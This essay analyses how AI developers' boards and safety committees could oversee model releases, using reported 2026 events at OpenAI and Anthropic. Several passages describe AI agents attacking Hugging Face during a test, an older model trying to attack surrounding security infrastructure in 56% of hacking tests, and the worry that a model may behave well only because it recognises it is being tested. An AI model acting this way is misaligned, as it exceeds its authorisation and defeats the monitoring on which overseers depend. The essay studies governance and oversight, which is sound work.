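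Neither of OpenAI's two posts about the August pause names the committee. The company's chief scientist briefed reporters on the pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it told users about its work, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) adds that the company's own researchers had voiced the concerns. A spokesperson did mention the committee in July, telling Fortune (2026) that it had oversight of the review of the Hugging Face attack.

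This is only weak evidence that the committee played no part. The public knows about the committee's two formal requests for a delay because Zico Kolter, its chair, testified about them in a lawsuit, and OpenAI might not announce a third. A chief executive who expects the committee to refuse may also withdraw a model first, as a German chief executive drops an acquisition that the chair of the supervisory board dislikes. The committee would then have influenced the decision without leaving a trace. Christiano wrote on joining the committee that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can't yet judge the committee that way.

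If managers did stop on their own, a defender of the existing arrangements might conclude that OpenAI doesn't need a more active committee, a view that would suit the managers.

 It also rests on a single summer, when the attack on Hugging Face had made caution popular inside the company and out.

The second-management objection is stronger at an AI developer in one respect, because the most effective safeguard at an ordinary company, forbidding analysts to comment on drafts, would be nearly useless. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, long before anyone proposed a release, and by the time a model is finished the committee may have only days to review it. Analysts would therefore have to follow a model through training, and they would form opinions, share some of them and end up reviewing a model they had helped to shape. A board could assign one group of analysts to follow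 the training and another to review the result, if it could find enough qualified people.

The related worry, that an informed board discourages initiative, is weaker. A safety committee only checks proposals and doesn't choose which products to build. In the earlier example, checking barely reduced the manager's effort when 90% of the checked proposals passed. If only half passed, his effort would fall from 0.80 to 0.56, so researchers would have to believe that the committee was reasonable to keep taking initiative.

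A sensible division would leave stops to engineers and managers and require the committee's consent for restarts, because a mistaken stop wastes computing time while a mistaken restart could cause another attack. Restarts are also rare and leave time for thought. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and someone other than those who want to resume could check whether that confidence was justified. The safety case for the September run, the argument that it was safe, relied on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. An analyst who tests assumptions like these is doing something close to internal audit.

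### What a staff might have told OpenAI's board in 2023

Any claim about what board staff would have changed in 2023 is inference. Helen Toner complained of three gaps in the board's knowledge, and an analyst could probably have found evidence to fill each one. Dozens of employees must have known that ChatGPT's launch was coming. A lawyer working for the board could have asked who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. An analyst could have compared what Altman told the directors about safety processes with the company's records.

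Altman may not have been hiding the ChatGPT launch from the board. People at OpenAI may not have thought it important enough to mention, but an analyst working for the board would have mentioned it anyway. The board also had little candour to lose by hiring staff, because on Toner's account Altman already told the directors less than they needed to know. A staff adds most to what a board knows when the chief executive tells it too little.

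A staff would have helped much less with the revolt by employees and investors that followed Altman's dismissal. With a documented record, the directors might have chosen a smaller step or explained themselves better, and some employees might have hesitated to join. But the employees' equity was worth more with Altman in charge, whatever the record showed. If the board's analysts had held the same equity, they might have been tempted to join the revolt too.

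By 2026 the more important question was whether researchers would speak up. Researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and even a candid chief executive can pass on only what his researchers tell him. Board analysts could hear from researchers directly, if the researchers felt safe speaking to them.

The risk of a board with two classes of director is greater at an AI developer than at a manufacturer. Most directors have some idea whether a factory is worth keeping, but few can assess the kind of test that OpenAI describes in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding security infrastructure instead. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to in 56% of the tests, while Astra did not in any. A director from business would need help to judge whether Astra was well behaved or had recognised that it was being tested.

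She would naturally turn to Kolter or Christiano. As on any board, deferring to experts helps only if they judge separately. Their different backgrounds help, but both depend largely on evidence that OpenAI's employees assemble, so the committee would gain more from a second source of evidence than from a third expert.

### A small pool of experts

The objection about capture by managers gains the most strength at AI developers. Few people can judge the evidence on a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence), and most of them have worked for a developer, would like to, or have friends who do. Christiano has served both OpenAI and Anthropic. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September drew wide attention to the risks, had also worked at OpenAI earlier, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

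Barring people from joining management for five years after they serve would put off good candidates even at an ordinary company, and it looks almost prohibitive here. A researcher who accepted the bar would give up the most interesting jobs in the field for longer than the field has existed in its present form, since ChatGPT did not exist five years before these events.

Equity makes this worse. Suppose a board analyst once worked for the company and still owns $2 million of its shares. If she recommends a delay that lowers the share price by 3%, she loses $60,000. If her shares are in a rival, the same delay may earn her money, and the company will say so when it disputes her advice. A board could require analysts to sell their shares, but a former employee of a private company may have no easy way to do so.

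The company also controls what outsiders can see. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two organisations examine internal records: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of humans losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI deserves credit for that, but it could have refused. NPR reports that independent researchers have since discovered further incidents that they say OpenAI knew about but did not disclose.

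Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety and on making its models follow human intentions: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by NPR, the three allege that OpenAI used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information.

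Balesni wrote that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, wrote that the company told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that "talking to METR was my job", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

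*OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, in Financial Express, reprints the reply from OpenAI's research leaders in full. They cite a thorough internal investigation and a breach of trust that went beyond what the three researchers had described in an open letter. They also say that OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources, the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Mowshowitz regards the dismissals as a tragedy whether or not OpenAI could justify them.

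Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI's silence about the details is normal in a dismissal, but it means nobody independent has weighed the evidence. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the case weakens the hope that employees will speak freely to a board's analysts. The company's managers decide what counts as sensitive, investigate breaches and choose the penalty, so an employee who answers an analyst's question can't be sure that managers will later agree he was allowed to. The three warned that their dismissal was already having a chilling effect on former colleagues. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but such an effect is plausible among people who saw a security guard walk a colleague out of the building.

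They addressed their letter to OpenAI's directors and its Safety and Security Committee, among others. A committee with its own lawyer could have examined the investigation and told the public whether it was fair, without publishing anything private.

Two rules would help in future cases. The committee's charter could let any employee give the committee's staff anything they ask for, and the company could be required to get the committee's consent before dismissing an employee who regularly deals with those staff. The drawback of the second rule is that an employee who had leaked secrets couldn't be dismissed until the committee was persuaded to consent. Sending requests in writing through the committee's chair, as in Germany, would be simpler and would give employees proof that they had been asked.

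### Founders, a foundation and suppliers

The objection that investors will capture the directors is weaker in its usual form, because outside investors don't choose a majority of either board. A hedge fund can't win seats at Anthropic by threatening a vote, because the founders would outvote it.

At Anthropic the founders are both managers and large shareholders, so capture by managers and capture by investors amount to the same thing. A director who owes her seat to the founders owes it partly to the chief executive. Founders who hold their shares for decades are as patient as Warren Buffett, and their reputations depend on the company's safety. But Edward Rock's remark that no one worries about managers capturing Buffett can't be applied to the founders, because they are managers themselves.

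OpenAI's Foundation has a subtler conflict, because its 26% stake in the company pays for its charitable work. A delay that lowers the company's value by 1% costs the Foundation about $2 billion, more than a hundred times the yearly cost of a large staffed board. A director who opposed the delay would be protecting grants for medicine or education rather than personal income, and could do so with a clear conscience, which makes the temptation harder to notice. A rule aimed at the company's own board requires its directors to ignore stockholders' financial interests on safety questions, but it helps only if they recognise that a question is about safety.

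Suppliers that are also shareholders have a different interest. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and sells it computing power, and Amazon and Google are in the same position at Anthropic. An ordinary shareholder loses from a pause only if it lowers the company's value, but a supplier may also lose sales, because a company that trains fewer models may buy less computing power. Google also competes with Anthropic, so it could gain from a delay as a rival while losing as a shareholder and supplier. These conflicting interests would make it hard to trust any of these companies as a relational investor that provided directors or analysts.

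Investors can put pressure on a board without choosing any of its directors. Anthropic expects to spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience while it "burns billions of dollars", in the words of The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). A company in that position may need to raise more money, and the people who provide it can ask why a model is late. The Standard's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk 'unacceptable'* (2026) reports that Altman told Fortune in September that it would be an ill-advised moment to go public "given everything happening with safety" and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. Anthropic went public two months later. Postponing a listing removes one source of pressure, but a private company that loses money still needs investors.

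### Salaries are cheap and delays are not

The cost of the staff themselves hardly matters at an AI developer. Even if Anthropic loses only $2 billion a year, the larger budget of $17 million would add less than 1% to the loss. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing alone to investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors.

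The break-even rule gives an equally lopsided answer when it includes losses to the public. Suppose a staffed board could remove a thousandth of Christiano's 4% risk of losing control of AI over the next year, or 0.004 percentage points. The $17 million would be worth spending if the damage from losing control exceeded $425 billion, and Christiano thinks most people could die. His figure is subjective and covers the whole industry, so one company's share is smaller.

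If the possible loss is large enough, this calculation justifies any board at any price, as long as the board has some chance of being useful. It therefore doesn't help distinguish a good staff from a bad one. Comparing the board with other uses of the money, such as more monitoring or more safety researchers, would be more helpful, but nobody has evidence on which of them reduces risk most.

Delay makes the cost objection serious. Suppose a new model adds $5 billion a year to sales. A week's delay could cost about $96 million, more than five times the yearly cost of the staffed board. If the staff caused one such delay a year, the total yearly cost would be $113 million, and the board would have to prevent a $100 billion disaster about once every 880 years to be worth its cost, instead of once every 5,900 years without the delay. That is still a low bar if everyone's losses count, but it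 may not be for shareholders, who could lose at most the value of the company.

Customers would take much of that $96 million to a rival, so the public would lose far less than the company. This is why developers care so much about what the others do. Toner described the companies as "locked in a race" in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), and asked whether the public could trust them to think about risk as it would like when a competitor is close behind. When OpenAI paused some training in August, Anthropic had just said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed its own safeguards. Axios noted that this could put the two on different release schedules while both were preparing to sell shares. In February, Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment to pause if its models outgrew its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI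 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's argument considered what happens if only one developer pauses.

That argument has some force, because a committee's delay could leave the public worse off if a careful company waits while a careless one releases its model. But any company can make this argument at any time, and no board can easily check it, because it depends on what rivals would do. An analyst who followed the rivals' models closely could at least tell the directors whether a delay would end the company's lead or only set it back a week.

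OpenAI's conduct suggests that managers can tolerate more delay than the argument implies. In August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", yet it paused again in September and then withheld a model just before its annual developer conference. But GPT-6 Astra was already on sale, so shelving its successor probably cost much less than withholding Astra would have.

A staff might even shorten delays, in which case the committee would cost the company more without one. Kolter testified that the committee's requests for more data had held up some releases. A part-time committee that first sees the evidence when managers have already decided to launch won't learn what is missing until then. An analyst who had followed the model from the start could have asked for the same data a month earlier, and the company could have collected it while other work went on.

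If developers agreed to wait, each would lose less by doing so. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting in September, but that a consensus may be difficult to reach. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies have since been planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, which they hope to launch by early 2027. If that body set a minimum period for reviewing a new model, a committee could use the time without losing customers to a rival. But a body run by the developers raises the same doubts about capture as a board chosen by a developer's managers.

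### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for developers to embed outside evaluators who would report incidents and track safety practices. NPR reports that he committed Anthropic to doing this regardless of what others did, and that Altman said shortly afterwards that OpenAI would follow. On 9 October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. If the plan works, it could provide much of what reformers want from a board staff without changing the board.

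Embedded evaluators largely avoid the second-management objection because, as Amodei describes them, they report and do not decide. They can still influence decisions, as the board's analyst influenced the division head. A researcher who sees an evaluator every day will ask her whether a planned test looks safe, and if the test goes wrong, the evaluator will have to report on a test she approved. But she can't veto a launch, so managers have less reason to clear everything with her first.

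Outside evaluators also don't change relations among directors. No director gains a staff that the others lack, and the chief executive can confide in the board without an analyst taking notes. The arrangement is cheap for the company too, particularly if one organisation works at several developers. That organisation can also compare them, which no single board's staff could do. But each company then has a reason to limit what the evaluators see, because they will also know its rivals' secrets.

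The objection that still applies to the evaluators is capture by managers. They come from the same small pool of experts, work in the company's offices under a contract with the company, and need its employees to explain what the records mean. Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. OpenAI has said that it remains committed to independent safety organisations, and it may well keep its word. But evaluators would have noticed that a company can keep that promise and still dismiss an employee who talks to them.

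Evaluators have one advantage over board analysts: they may be able to publish. An analyst who finds a problem can only tell the directors, and at Wells Fargo the directors had the relevant reports and failed to act on them. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack reached the public, and Korbak credits it with revealing the scale of what had happened. A published finding reaches regulators, journalists and customers even if the board ignores it. But a company will be more careful about what it shows someone who can publish, so the directors might learn more from a discreet analyst.

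Public reports don't necessarily help a committee that has to decide on a launch next week. The evaluators would also have to report to the committee, early enough to affect its decision, and answer its questions. An obvious model is the outside auditor of a listed American company. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the audit committee hires and oversees the auditor and pays it with the company's money. If OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee hired the evaluators in the same way, it would have something close to a staff without having to maintain a permanent office in quiet years.

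The contract would then need a clause on who can end it and for what reasons. If managers can end it at short notice, an evaluator about to report something embarrassing is in the same position as a full-time director who opposes the chief executive shortly before her own renewal.
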